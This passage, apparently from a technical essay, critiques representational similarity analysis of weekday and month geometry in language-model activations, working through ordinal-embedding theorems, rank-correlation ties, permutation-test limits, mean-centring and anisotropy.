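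A plot of the near-equidistant ring's first two principal components shows a perfect circle with the days in calendar order. This circle accounts for 35% of the variance, and the other 65% lies in four dimensions that the plot omits. Seven exactly equidistant points, which have no order, would have 33% of their variance in any two dimensions.

Cosine distance does not distinguish the two rings either. In both rings, every day is equally far from the average of all seven, so after mean-centring, cosine distance always increases with straight-line distance. David and Fomin's procedure would therefore give both rings a score of 1.

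In measured data, tiny deviations would break the ties among the distances. The open lines would still all have the same score, 0.98, and so would the rings, at 0.94.

### How order alone can recover a map

The methods of Shepard and Kruskal, known as non-metric multidimensional scaling, nevertheless draw maps from order alone. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, credits Shepard's two 1962 papers with starting the development. Shepard's computer program looked for points whose distances had the same order as the dissimilarities, in as few dimensions as possible.

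In 1964, Kruskal, in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, gave the search an explicit goal. The researcher chooses a number of dimensions, and the computer starts from some arrangement of points with distances $d_p$. Among all sets of numbers that follow the order of the data, it finds the set $\hat d_p$ closest to those distances. Kruskal's measure of the mismatch, called stress, is

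$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_p (d_p-\hat d_p)^2}{\sum_p d_p^2}}$$

The computer then shifts the points to reduce the stress and repeats the calculation until it can't improve the fit. The method uses only the order of the dissimilarities, yet it produces a map with definite distances.

Matching ranks can tightly constrain the shape because the number of distances grows much faster than the number of coordinates as points are added. A hundred points in a plane have 200 coordinates but 4,950 distances, and ranking those distances fixes the result of about 12 million pairwise comparisons. Moving one point changes 99 distances, so even a small move is likely to reverse some comparison. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, prove a result of this kind for $n$ points in a cube with sides of length 1. They move every point at random within a distance slightly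 larger than $1/n$, then check, for each point, which of two others is closer to it. The probability that all these comparisons stay the same falls at least exponentially as $n$ grows.

Seven points in six dimensions have 21 distances, and it takes 21 numbers to describe their arrangement apart from its position and rotation, so there are no surplus distances. The distances can be in any order, because we can start with seven equidistant points and slightly lengthen or shorten each distance to produce the order we want.

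Non-metric scaling has the same limitation. The distances between points on a right-angle path have the same ranks as those on a straight line, so a program given only the ranks will find a perfect fit in one dimension. If it is set to use as few dimensions as possible, it will draw a straight line. The map shows the simplest arrangement with the observed order of distances, which may not be the one that produced the data.

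### When order does determine shape

Shepard gave a theoretical argument for the method in 1966. As Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding*, he considered an infinite set of items that fills the whole space. Suppose someone rearranges the items without changing which of any two is closer to a third. Items equally far from a given item must stay equally far from it, so every sphere becomes another sphere. Only two kinds of rearrangement do this. One is a similarity transformation, which can move, rotate, reflect and rescale the whole set. The other involves an inversion, which turns a sphere inside out, and Shepard ruled it out because it would change the order of the distances.

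Arias-Castro and colleagues point out that Shepard tacitly assumed that the rearranged items fill the space too. They prove a more general result by another route, in which the items need only fill a region that contains a solid ball. (Their proof works in two or more dimensions.)

Real data are finite, and the proof for finite sets came much later. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved that the full order of the distances approximately fixes a large finite set of points up to a similarity transformation, as researchers had conjectured since the 1960s. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, simplified the proof and extended the result to more kinds of region.

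The theorem starts with a region $U$ of $d$-dimensional space that is bounded, connected and open. A connected region is in one piece, and an open region has a small $d$-dimensional ball of room around each of its points. The points $x_1, x_2, \dots$ lie in $U$ and become dense in it, so that every spot in the region eventually has points arbitrarily close by. For each $n$, let $y_1,\dots,y_n$ be points that also lie in $d$-dimensional space, within some fixed bounded area, and whose distances respect the order of the originals:

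$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert<\lVert x_k-x_l\rVert \implies \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\le\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert\quad\text{for all } i,j,k,l\le n$$

The theorem states that there are then similarity transformations $S_n$ for which

$$\max_{i\le n}\,\lVert y_i-S_n(x_i)\rVert\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

In this limit, the two sets of points have the same metric shape. Arias-Castro also proves that the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap, meaning the greatest distance from any spot in $U$ to the nearest point. A version of the theorem holds even if we know only which of two points is closer to a third.

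Midpoints make it possible to work out the ratio of two distances using only comparisons. Let M be the point halfway between A and B. No other point is as close as M to both A and B, which is a fact about comparisons alone. If the rearranged points also fill their region, the point that corresponds to M must lie halfway between those that correspond to A and B. Repeated halving gives quarters, eighths and smaller fractions, which can be used to measure all the other distances.

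This reasoning fails for the right-angle path. On the straight line, Tuesday is halfway between Monday and Wednesday. On the right-angle path, Tuesday is still the day closest to both, but it lies off to one side, at distance 1 from each. The point halfway between Monday and Wednesday is 0.71 from each, but no day is there to compare with Tuesday, so the ranks can't show that the path bends.

### Why seven to twelve centroids fail the conditions

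When the theorem is applied to weekdays, the $x$ points are the hypothesised arrangement, such as a flat ring, and the $y$ points are the centroids. All the comparisons must be correct. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) studies the problem with errors in the comparisons, which are common in human judgements. A different choice of prompts would shift the centroids slightly, and in a near-equidistant ring a 1% shift could change the order of the distances. The scores in real experiments are also below 1, which leaves more shapes possible.

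Even with perfect distance comparisons, seven points are too few to determine the shape. Suppose we also knew that the weekday centroids lie in a plane, which rules out the near-equidistant ring. Stretching a flat ring by 24% in one direction makes it an oval, but days three steps apart are still farther from each other than days two steps apart, and neighbours are still closest. If the stretch breaks all the ties, the oval scores 0.94, the same as a circle with only tiny irregularities.

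Ellenberg and Jain give an explicit error bound for points on a line, using only comparisons of which of two points is closer to a third. For seven evenly spaced points on an interval of length 1, it guarantees only that a second set with the same comparisons can be matched to the first within 0.85, which is almost the whole interval. Their formula needs about 90 evenly spaced points to guarantee an error below 0.1. (These are worst-case guarantees, and the true uncertainty may be much smaller.)

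They also show that when a large gap separates two clusters of points on a line, the clusters can move any distance farther apart without changing the order of the distances between points. Suppose the weekdays had positions 0 to 4, and Saturday and Sunday had positions 10 and 11. Moving the weekend to 1000 and 1001 would leave all 21 distances in the same order.

More prompts would make the seven centroids more precise but wouldn't add any new ones. A researcher might try to fill the gaps with intermediate cases, such as late on Monday, or either Monday or Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* tested several in Llama-3.1-8B and found very little between the days. Mentioning a clock time moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the activation mainly towards the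 centre of the ring rather than along it.

Ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps either. For each excerpt, *Spokes, not a Ring* subtracted the shift that the wording caused in the activations for all seven days. The activations then formed seven clusters with a scatter of 0.23 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. More text of this kind would fill out the clusters but not the space between them.

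Using individual activations instead of centroids would give many more points, but those points would have to fill a region in every dimension in which they vary. In a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it takes more than 190,000 points to put every spot within 0.1 of a point. That is nearly four times the number of excerpts in *Spokes, not a Ring*, and individual activations vary in far more than six dimensions.

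Even points that fill a curve would not satisfy the theorem, because they are not dense in any open region of a plane or higher-dimensional space. A straight line and a semicircle with infinitely many points on each, matched by position along their length, still have all their distances in the same order. Closed rings with different shapes can also have matching ranks. One example is a curve that goes once around a circle in one plane while going three times around a circle of half the radius in a second, perpendicular plane. Its distances have the same order as those of a flat circle.

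The theorem also requires both sets of points to have the same fixed dimension. A straight line has one dimension and a flat ring has two, but $N$ centroids can span up to $N-1$, which is six for weekdays and eleven for months. David and Fomin mention this limit as one reason RSA behaves well on activations, since a dozen centroids don't form a high-dimensional cloud. But the limit doesn't help determine the shape, because $N-1$ dimensions allow any order of the distances. David and Fomin also estimate that an imposed weekday ring in Gemma-31B has an effective dimension of about 4, where a flat ring would have 2, so the extra dimensions matter in practice.

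### Does the theorem extend to cosine distances?

The theorem above is about straight-line distances, while David and Fomin use cosine distances. Dividing each vector by its length places it on a sphere of radius 1, where the squared straight-line distance between two points is exactly twice their cosine distance. Ranking pairs of points on the sphere by either distance therefore gives the same order.

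In *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) proved a counterpart of the theorem for points on a sphere. In the limit of many points, knowing which of two points is more similar to a third, for every three points, determines the arrangement up to rotation and reflection. Rescaling is no longer possible because the sphere has a fixed size.

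They stress that the earlier results for ordinary space don't directly imply this one. On a circle, matching ranks don't always determine the shape. If points lie within half of a circle and all the angles between them are halved, the points then occupy a quarter of the circle, but their distances keep the same order. A related problem is locating one unknown point from the order of its similarities to landmarks whose positions are known. Coda and Arias-Castro show that landmarks filling any small patch are enough on a sphere in three or more dimensions, but on a circle they require the landmarks to fill at least half of it.

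Weekday centroids don't meet the conditions of the spherical theorem either. After mean-centring, they span up to six dimensions, so their directions lie on a sphere whose surface has up to five dimensions, and seven points can't fill a patch of that surface. Cosine distances also don't depend on how far each centroid is from the average, so even unlimited comparisons would determine only the centroids' directions.

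### Does it help to measure distance along a path?

In *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, Le Gouic (2019) proves a theorem about complete geodesic spaces. In a geodesic space, any two points have another point exactly halfway between them, and distance is the length of the shortest path within the space, like the distance between two runners measured around a circular track. If two such spaces correspond point for point and their distances have the same order, all the distances in one are a constant multiple of those in the other. The proof again uses midpoints. The theorem has no condition about dimension, but it covers rings and other curves only when distance is measured along them.

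The right-angle path is consistent with this theorem. Le Gouic notes that a function applied to all the distances can preserve their order and still give valid distances. The square root does this. But the result is a geodesic space only if the function multiplies every distance by the same constant. The square root doesn't, so the right-angle path has no midpoints.

The theorem does not apply to straight-line distances between activations on a ring, because a ring is not geodesic under those distances. Le Gouic points out that a set in ordinary space is geodesic under straight-line distances only if it is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A ring isn't convex, because the segment from Monday to Thursday crosses its empty middle.

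A researcher could instead measure distance along a curve drawn through the centroids. Le Gouic's version of the theorem for finite sets of points has an error bound of about 29 times the longest distance for seven evenly spaced points on a ring, which is too large to constrain the distances. With enough points, the order would determine the lengths along the curve but not how the curve bends. A circle and an oval of the same circumference have identical distances along the path, as do a straight line and a semicircle of the same length. To draw the curve, the researcher would also have to decide beforehand which days are neighbours and whether Sunday connects to Monday, which is part of what the comparison with a template is meant to test.

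## How high can the score be when the shape is wrong?

A score of about 0.6 can't distinguish a ring from a line, because seven evenly spaced points on a straight line score 0.62 against the ring template. Scores near 0.6 are common in practice. When David and Fomin's prompts specified no order, Gemma-31B's weekdays scored 0.59 against the natural ring at the weekday token, and David and Fomin label that arrangement a ring.

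### A straight line scored as a ring

The straight line has six different distances. The six neighbouring pairs occupy ranks 1 to 6, so each gets the average, 3.5. The ring template has three different values with seven pairs each, so its ranks are 4, 11 and 18.

| Steps apart on the line | Pairs | Rank on the line | Steps apart on the ring | Rank on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 |
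| 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 13.5 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 17 | 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 19.5 | 2 | 11 |
| 6 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 4 |

Both sets of ranks average 11. Subtracting 11 from each rank, multiplying the two results for every pair and adding them up gives 315 + 0 + 70 + 126 + 0 − 70 = 441, with one term for each row. The squared differences from 11 add up to 735 for the line and 686 for the ring, so

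$$\rho=\frac{441}{\sqrt{735\times 686}}\approx 0.62$$

Only the Monday and Sunday pair, in the last row, lowers the score. The three pairs that are four steps apart on the line are three apart on the ring, but they raise the score because they are among the farthest pairs in both shapes. A semicircle and a right-angle path give the pairs the same ranks as the straight line, so they also score 0.62.

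The wrong shape scores higher when there are more points. For twelve points, the same calculation gives $15{,}930/\sqrt{23{,}595\times 23{,}220}\approx 0.68$, and the score approaches 0.75 as the number of points grows.

David and Fomin declared either a cycle or an open line over the seven weekdays and scored both results against the ring template. Gemma-31B scored 0.72 for the cycle and 0.39 for the line, but Qwen-27B scored 0.71 and 0.65. A score of 0.65 could come from a line or from an irregular ring that the model failed to open. David and Fomin conclude from a different measurement that Qwen-27B opened the ring only partly.

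Days arranged in a straight line could not produce Gemma-31B's imposed score of 0.87 in the main experiment, but they could produce Qwen-27B's 0.67 and Gemma-E2B's 0.60. Those two scores are still good evidence that the days follow the declared order.

### Subtracting the line score

An obvious remedy is to subtract the line score from the ring score, as David and Fomin did for everyday nouns. They call the difference dRSA. For seven points, dRSA is 1 − 0.62 = +0.38 on a perfect ring and 0.62 − 1 = −0.38 on a perfect line. For twelve points, the values are +0.32 and −0.32.

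The values in between are harder to interpret. Suppose a circle has eight evenly spaced places and the seven days fill all but one, which leaves a gap between Sunday and Monday. This horseshoe fits both templates well. It is also possible to arrange seven points so that the ring template fits only moderately and the line template doesn't fit at all:

| Arrangement of seven days | Ring score | Line score | dRSA |
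|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.62 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Horseshoe with one empty place | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.06 |
| Even ring | 1.00 | 0.62 | +0.38 |
| Sunday and Monday closest, neighbours farther apart | 0.70 | 0.00 | +0.70 |

In the last arrangement, the pairs six and five steps apart on the line are the closest, followed by the pairs one, four, two and three steps apart. This arrangement is a much worse ring than the even one, but its dRSA is nearly twice as high. A dRSA near zero is also ambiguous, since it can mean both templates fit well or neither does. The two scores therefore need to be reported alongside their difference.

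For the weekdays in Gemma-31B, David and Fomin report a dRSA of −0.06 when the prompt gave a plain list and +0.16 when it added that the last day leads back to the first. A clean line would score −0.38 and an even ring +0.38, so the prompts produced neither. The change of 0.22 is less than a third of the distance between those two scores. For Qwen-27B, the same addition changed the value from −0.29 to −0.08. All four values are averages over only three scrambles.

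The ideal range also depends on the distance measure. The table uses straight-line distances, but David and Fomin use cosine distances after mean-centring. With cosine distances, an even ring still has a dRSA of +0.38, but a right-angle path has −0.19 instead of −0.38, and the horseshoe has +0.19 instead of +0.06. So Gemma-31B's +0.16 is about what a horseshoe with a visible gap would produce. The model's closure ratio of 1.09 is evidence against such a gap, but the dRSA alone is not. The +0.31 that David and Fomin report for everyday nouns in a declared cycle fits a closed ring better.

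### What ties do to the score

Measured distances are almost never exactly equal, so they can't quite reach a score of 1 against a template with ties. Suppose $n$ measured distances are all different and respect every inequality in the template. If the template has groups of tied pairs with sizes $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the score is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\sum_g (t_g^3-t_g)}{n^3-n}}$$

For the seven-point ring, $n$ is 21 and there are three groups of seven, so the maximum is 0.94. The maximum is 0.98 for both the seven-point line and the twelve-point ring.

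Spearman's correlation can favour a template with ties over a more detailed one, even though ties keep its maximum score below 1, because a template that predicts no order within a group can't get that order wrong. Suppose eight distances have a true order from 1 to 8, and noise changes their measured ranks to 2, 3, 1, 4, 6, 7, 5, 8. A template that predicts the full true order scores 0.86, while one that predicts only that the first four distances are smaller than the last four scores 0.87.

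| Coefficient | Full true order | Four small, four large |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Kendall's $\tau_A$ | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Spearman with ties broken at random | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Spearman's correlation is slightly higher for the crude template, even though the full one is correct and the noise preserved most of the order within each group. Nili and colleagues found the same problem in simulated brain responses to 92 images. Two templates that only sorted the images into categories scored significantly higher than the geometry that had generated the data. With Kendall's $\tau_A$, the true geometry scored highest.

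Kendall's $\tau_A$ compares every distance with every other. If $C$ is the number of comparisons that come out the same way in the data and the template, and $D$ is the number that come out in opposite ways,

$$\tau_A=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A comparison that is tied in the template counts in the denominator but not in $C$ or $D$, so leaving an order unspecified adds nothing to the template's score.

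The drawback of $\tau_A$ is that it takes much longer to compute for large matrices. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, recommend a faster alternative, which the statistician Maurice Kendall described in 1948. It is the average Spearman correlation that would result from breaking every tie at random. No random draws are necessary, because the average has an exact formula. With $r_p$ and $s_p$ again standing for the ranks of pair $p$ in the two lists, and tied values sharing their average rank, it is

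$$\rho_a=\frac{12}{n^3-n}\sum_p (r_p-\bar r)(s_p-\bar s)$$

$\rho_a$ has the same numerator as Spearman's formula, but its denominator is the one for lists without ties. If the measured distances are all different, $\rho_a$ is Spearman's correlation multiplied by the template's maximum, which is 0.944 for the ring of seven and 0.977 for the line. Ties therefore add about 0.04 to the dRSA of an even ring and less than 0.05 to the dRSA of any other arrangement of seven points. This effect is too small to explain Gemma-31B's +0.16, though it could change the sign of a value near zero.

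Neither coefficient solves the earlier problem. A straight line still has a $\rho_a$ of 0.57 against the ring template, compared with 0.89 for a perfect ring with no exact ties.

### A tree template that tests only depth

Some templates test less than the name of the shape suggests. David and Fomin declared a family tree over 31 everyday nouns, with two children per parent and four generations below the root. When prompts only asked the model to consider an item, the distances tracked depth in the tree with a score of 0.73 in Gemma-31B and 0.63 in Qwen-27B. For a smaller tree with two generations below the root, the scores were 0.92 and 0.89.

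Depth is only part of a tree's structure. The natural template for depth is the number of generations between two items, so all items of the same generation are at distance 0. The natural template for the whole tree is the number of parent–child links on the path between two items. Two of the youngest items on opposite sides of the tree are at distance 0 in the first template and at distance 8, the maximum, in the second. A parent and its child are one link apart, the minimum for two items in a tree, but parent–child pairs were the farthest apart in Gemma-31B's activations.

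Over the 465 pairs of a 31-item tree, the depth and tree-distance templates have a correlation of −0.42. A model that arranged the nouns perfectly by generation would therefore score −0.42 for tree distance. If two templates have a correlation of $c$ and the data score $a$ on the first, the highest possible score on the second is $ac+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)}$. With a depth score of 0.73, the tree-distance score is at most about 0.32.

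There is also some evidence of branches. Among the youngest items, those with a more recent common ancestor were closer together. But when David and Fomin shuffled the statements so that siblings were no longer listed together, some of this closeness disappeared, so it came partly from the wording of the prompt. They "do not claim a faithful tree embedding", and the depth result doesn't depend on one.

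Even the depth score may reflect something simpler than a tree. David and Fomin also declared a tree over the seven weekdays and report depth scores of 0.67 for Gemma-31B and 0.68 for Qwen-27B. Suppose that tree had one root, two children and four grandchildren, but the model's distances only separated days with children from days without, and were otherwise in random order. The depth score would then average 0.68. The weekday scores therefore don't establish that either model represents three generations.

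For the 31 nouns, two such clusters would average 0.57, not far below Qwen-27B's 0.63. Gemma-31B's 0.73 is further above that figure, so real differences between generations are more plausible there, and David and Fomin report that items of the same depth formed bands. A template based only on whether an item has children would directly test whether the scores depend on those differences. If it scored as high as the depth template, there would be no reason to conclude that the model represents depth.

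### How small can the p-value be?

In their permutation test, David and Fomin shuffle the item names 2,000 times for each declared order. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.

The seven days can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but each order has the same ring template as 13 others, so there are only 5,040 / 14 = 360 distinct rings. Even if the declared ring scores higher than every other, the p-value can't be below 1/360, or about 0.003. With five items there would be only 12 distinct rings, so no result could reach the usual 5% threshold. With twelve items there are about 20 million, so the limit no longer matters.

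Both large models passed the test in all ten scrambles of every set. For the twelve-item sets, none of the 2,000 shuffles reached the observed score, which David and Fomin report as p < 0.001. For the seven-item sets, the p-values were at most 0.005 in Gemma-31B and 0.008 in Qwen-27B.

David and Fomin counted 15 tied best orders for Gemma-31B's weekdays, not 14, and suggest that a few similar orders happened to tie with the declared one. But the 13 equivalents of any such order would tie too, so the total would be 28 or 42. They may have counted the declared order twice, once on its own and once among its 14 versions.

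They also equate these 15 orders with the roughly 15 shuffles out of 2,000 that reached the observed score, but the two numbers measure different things. A single best ring would turn up in only about five or six of the shuffles (2,000 / 360). Fifteen shuffles suggest that two or three rings scored at least as high as the declared one. This is still a strong result out of 360, but the declared order was probably not always the best fit. With only 360 rings, a researcher can score them all and avoid the uncertainty of random shuffles.

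Nili and colleagues say that label shuffling needs at least seven items, and their toolbox requires 20 by default because nobody had validated the procedure for very small sets. David and Fomin's sets of seven and twelve are both below that default.

A standard significance table would be no better, because it assumes that the 21 distances are independent. Each day's centroid contributes to six of them, so one misplaced day changes all six. Label shuffling accounts for this by moving a day's six distances together. The table would give a correlation of 0.62 a one-sided p-value of about 0.001, which is lower than label shuffling can give for any ring of seven.

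### What a small p-value rules out

A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the names are matched to the centroids without regard to the declared order. For Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, an accidental match between the geometry and the prompt is therefore very unlikely, especially since all ten scrambles gave the same result.

A significant result from shuffling the labels does not show that the centroids form a ring. Seven points on a straight line, in weekday order, also get the lowest possible p-value against the ring template. Their score is only 0.62, but each of the other 359 possible ring orders fits them worse. A near-equidistant ring, in which the order changes the distances by only 1% or 2%, gets the lowest p-value too. A significant result also doesn't show where the order comes from. If the centroids followed the order in which the prompt lists the days, shuffling the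 labels would still destroy the match, and the result would be significant.

Schütt and colleagues call a test against chance "a low bar" and expect most models to pass it. In vision research, very different representations often have positively correlated distances, because images that look almost the same are close together in all of them. Schütt and colleagues warn against treating a significant score as evidence for a particular model, known as the single-model-significance fallacy. A researcher should instead compare the model with rivals.

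Label shuffling can't show whether a ring fits better than a line. As Nili and colleagues explain, it simulates data that are unrelated to both templates. The comparison requires an estimate of how much the difference in fit would vary if both templates fitted equally well. In brain studies, researchers usually get this estimate from the variation between people.

Another approach is to resample the items, but in simulations by Schütt and colleagues, this estimated the uncertainty accurately only with 40 or more items. With fewer, it overestimated the uncertainty, which made real differences harder to detect. They add that a study which includes every relevant item doesn't need to generalise to others, and give the five fingers of a hand as an example. The seven weekdays are also a complete set. The prompt wording and the declared order can still vary, so a language-model study could calculate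 dRSA separately for many wordings and many orders and report the spread, though this would take more than three scrambles.

### Is a low score due to noise or to the wrong shape?

A score of 0.6 might mean that the template is wrong, or that it is right and the measurements are noisy. Neuroscientists separate these cases by estimating a noise ceiling, the score the true geometry would be expected to get given the noise in the data.

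Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling from the differences between people. For an upper bound, they find the dissimilarity matrix with the highest possible average correlation with everyone's data. No template can do better, but this bound overestimates the ceiling because the matrix was fitted to the same data. For a lower bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of the others. If the best template falls below this range, a better template should exist. If it reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, the researcher needs better data before drawing finer distinctions.

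In a language model, the noise comes from the choice of prompts, so different sets of prompts can take the place of different people. David and Fomin provide a rough version of this check. They computed one distance matrix from questions about a single step and another from questions about one to six steps. In Qwen-27B, the two matrices had a correlation of 0.93, but they scored only 0.64 and 0.56 against the imposed ring. The distances were nearly the same for both sets of questions, so noise can't explain most of the gap between these scores and the maximum of 0.94. Qwen-27B seems to have arranged the days consistently in a shape that is not an even ring. (The second set includes the questions from the first, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is.)

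In Gemma-31B, the two matrices agreed less well, at 0.74, and their scores were 0.67 and 0.81. The choice of questions evidently matters here, and more prompts could remove some of the shortfall. A proper estimate would require splitting the prompts into halves and computing the centroids from each.

A perfect line can score 0.62 against a ring, but a modest RSA score can also come from a fairly close match between the underlying quantities. In *Effect sizes from representational similarity analysis are too small*, Thornton simulated pairs of quantities with a known correlation, then correlated the distances computed from each. The correlation between the distances was roughly the square of the original correlation, and lower still when there were few items. Two quantities with a correlation of 0.7 would therefore have distances with a correlation of about 0.49. Thornton bases this on simulation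 and does not offer a proof.

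## How do choices made before ranking change the result?

Before ranking any distances, a researcher chooses which token and layer to read, which prompts to average over, whether to subtract the average, and how to measure distance. These choices can affect the result more than the choice of model does. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, measured how twelve small models arrange 21 emotions, such as "calm" and "hostile". With the same procedure throughout, the distance matrices of models from five families correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong then changed eight details of a procedure at once, including the prompts, the layer, the token position and the centring. The matrices from the two versions correlated at only 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. (Jeong describes one version inconsistently, so numerical precision may have changed too, and the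 experiment can't show which detail mattered most.)

### Why raw cosines are all close to 1

Activations in a language model tend to share one dominant direction, which makes all the cosines between them high. This is called anisotropy. Jeong measures it as the average cosine between activations for twenty unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." and "Paris is the capital of France." This average ranged from 0.49 in one version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which has had no training to follow instructions.

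David and Fomin found the same thing in Gemma-31B's redefined weekdays. Before centring, the average cosine was 0.986 (about 9.6 degrees) between neighbours in the imposed order and 0.979 (about 11.8 degrees) between neighbours in the natural order. They call mean-centring essential because it removes the shared direction and exposes the order.

To see what centring does, suppose the seven days of the week lie on a flat ring of radius 1, and every activation also contains a shared component of length 5 at right angles to the ring.

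| Steps apart | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.986 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.953 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.927 | −0.90 |

The ring is small compared with its distance from the origin, so the vectors from the origin to the days all point in nearly the same direction. Centring moves the origin to the middle of the ring, so the vectors then point in very different directions.

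The order of the cosines is the same in both columns, however, so the RSA score is 1 either way. A rank correlation doesn't need the gaps to be large. When the shared component has a length $M$ much greater than the differences between items, the raw cosine distance between centroids $c_i$ and $c_j$ is approximately

$$1-\cos(c_i,c_j)\approx\frac{\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2}{2M^2}$$

where $u_i$ is the part of $c_i$ at right angles to the shared direction. Raw cosines therefore rank the pairs almost as straight-line distances between these parts would. Centring matters to the ranks only because it replaces this comparison with one of directions from the average, and the two can disagree when some items lie farther from the average than others. David and Fomin centred the activations for every score they report, so it isn't clear how much their scores depend on it.

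Ranking also discards the size of the gaps between distances. As cosine distances, David and Fomin's averages are 0.014 for imposed neighbours and 0.021 for natural neighbours, a ratio of 1.5. The expected ratio would be about 3.1 if the days formed a flat ring in a randomly scrambled order, and 1 if they were all equally far apart. So Gemma-31B's days probably differ in many ways unrelated to the imposed ring, or keep some of their natural order. A rank correlation could miss this, because it could give the same score for a ratio of 1.5 as for 3.1.

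### What centring can cost

Subtracting the same vector from every centroid changes the cosine distances but not the Euclidean ones, because the subtracted vector cancels:

$$(x-m)-(y-m)=x-y$$

With cosine distances, centring can discard most of the order it is meant to expose. Suppose twelve months lie at equal intervals along a straight line. After centring, six lie on each side of the average. Every pair then has a cosine distance of either 0, if both months are on the same side and so point in the same direction, or 2, if they are on opposite sides and point in opposite directions.

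There are 30 pairs with distance 0 and 36 with distance 2. Correlating them with the two templates gives:

| Distance measure | Line score | Ring score | Ring minus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1.00 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| Cosine after centring | 0.70 | 0.54 | −0.16 |

The months form a perfect line but score only 0.70 against their own template, and the difference between the two templates is half as large. Reordering the months within each half of the year would not change any of these cosine distances. Two tight clusters, January to June and July to December, would also get the same scores.

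If the seven days lie on a straight line, the middle day is exactly at the average and has no direction from it. In real data it would be slightly off the average, and if that offset were at right angles to the line, the seven days would score 0.56 against the ring. The earlier figure of 0.62 for a straight line or a right-angle path applies to Euclidean distances. With centred cosines, a right-angle path scores 0.69, so an open arrangement could produce Qwen-27B's imposed score of 0.67 under the measure that David and Fomin used.

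Centred cosines also depend on which items are in the set. If twelve points lie at positions 1 to 12 on a line, their average is 6.5. Points 5 and 8 are on opposite sides of the average, so their centred cosine distance is 2. Removing points 9 to 12 lowers the average to 4.5, which puts 5 and 8 on the same side and reduces their cosine distance to 0. The Euclidean distance between them stays the same.

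Euclidean distance has a drawback too, because an item with an unusually large activation can be far from all the others even if its direction is typical. Since the two measures fail in different ways, reporting scores for both would show whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

### Rescaling the finished matrix

A researcher might instead try to correct for anisotropy after computing the distances, by subtracting a baseline from every entry and dividing by the spread of the entries. Jeong tried this and points out that it can't change the result. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number leaves every rank in place, so Spearman's correlation stays the same. Pearson's correlation also stays the same, because its numerator and denominator scale by the same factor. A correction can change the score if it alters the vectors before the distances are computed, as mean-centring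 does.

Centring doesn't always solve the problem. Jeong had already subtracted the average over all the emotions, but the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which had an anisotropy of 0.997, still correlated with the other eleven models at only 0.17 to 0.25. Jeong attributes these low correlations to noise, and recommends reporting each model's anisotropy beside its scores and treating the scores as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about 0.95.

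Another possible explanation is that a few strong directions remained after centring. Many pairs of emotions would then point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions, as in the line of months, and the distances would be widely spread. The entries in this model's matrix had a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with less than 0.13 in the base models of the five other families. Jeong did not test the effect of removing such directions.

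### How a large feature hides a small one

Squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences between two activations across all dimensions. A feature that varies a lot therefore contributes more than one that varies little, regardless of which is more important to the model.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. If the two features occupy perpendicular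 directions, a difference in the easy feature adds about ten times as much to the squared distance between two activations as a difference in the hard one.

This imbalance made the RSA results misleading. Networks trained on both features had distances much like those of networks trained only on the easy feature, and very different from those of networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't even look particularly similar to each other, partly because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. A noise ceiling based on agreement between networks would count such differences as noise, although all the networks solve the same task.

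The hard feature was still important despite being small. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along its direction, the network changed its answer about that feature and kept its answer about the easy one. Changing the answer took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one.

Switching to cosine distance did not fix the problem. Giving every direction equal weight, as whitened comparisons roughly do, creates a different one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all but two dimensions of the simple network ultimately have no effect on its behaviour, so equal weights would mostly amplify noise. The feature that a network learns most easily also may not account for the most variance. In one experiment with images of single objects, colour accounted for more variance in some networks and shape accounted for more in ResNets (a common type of image network), although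 both types learned colour more easily.

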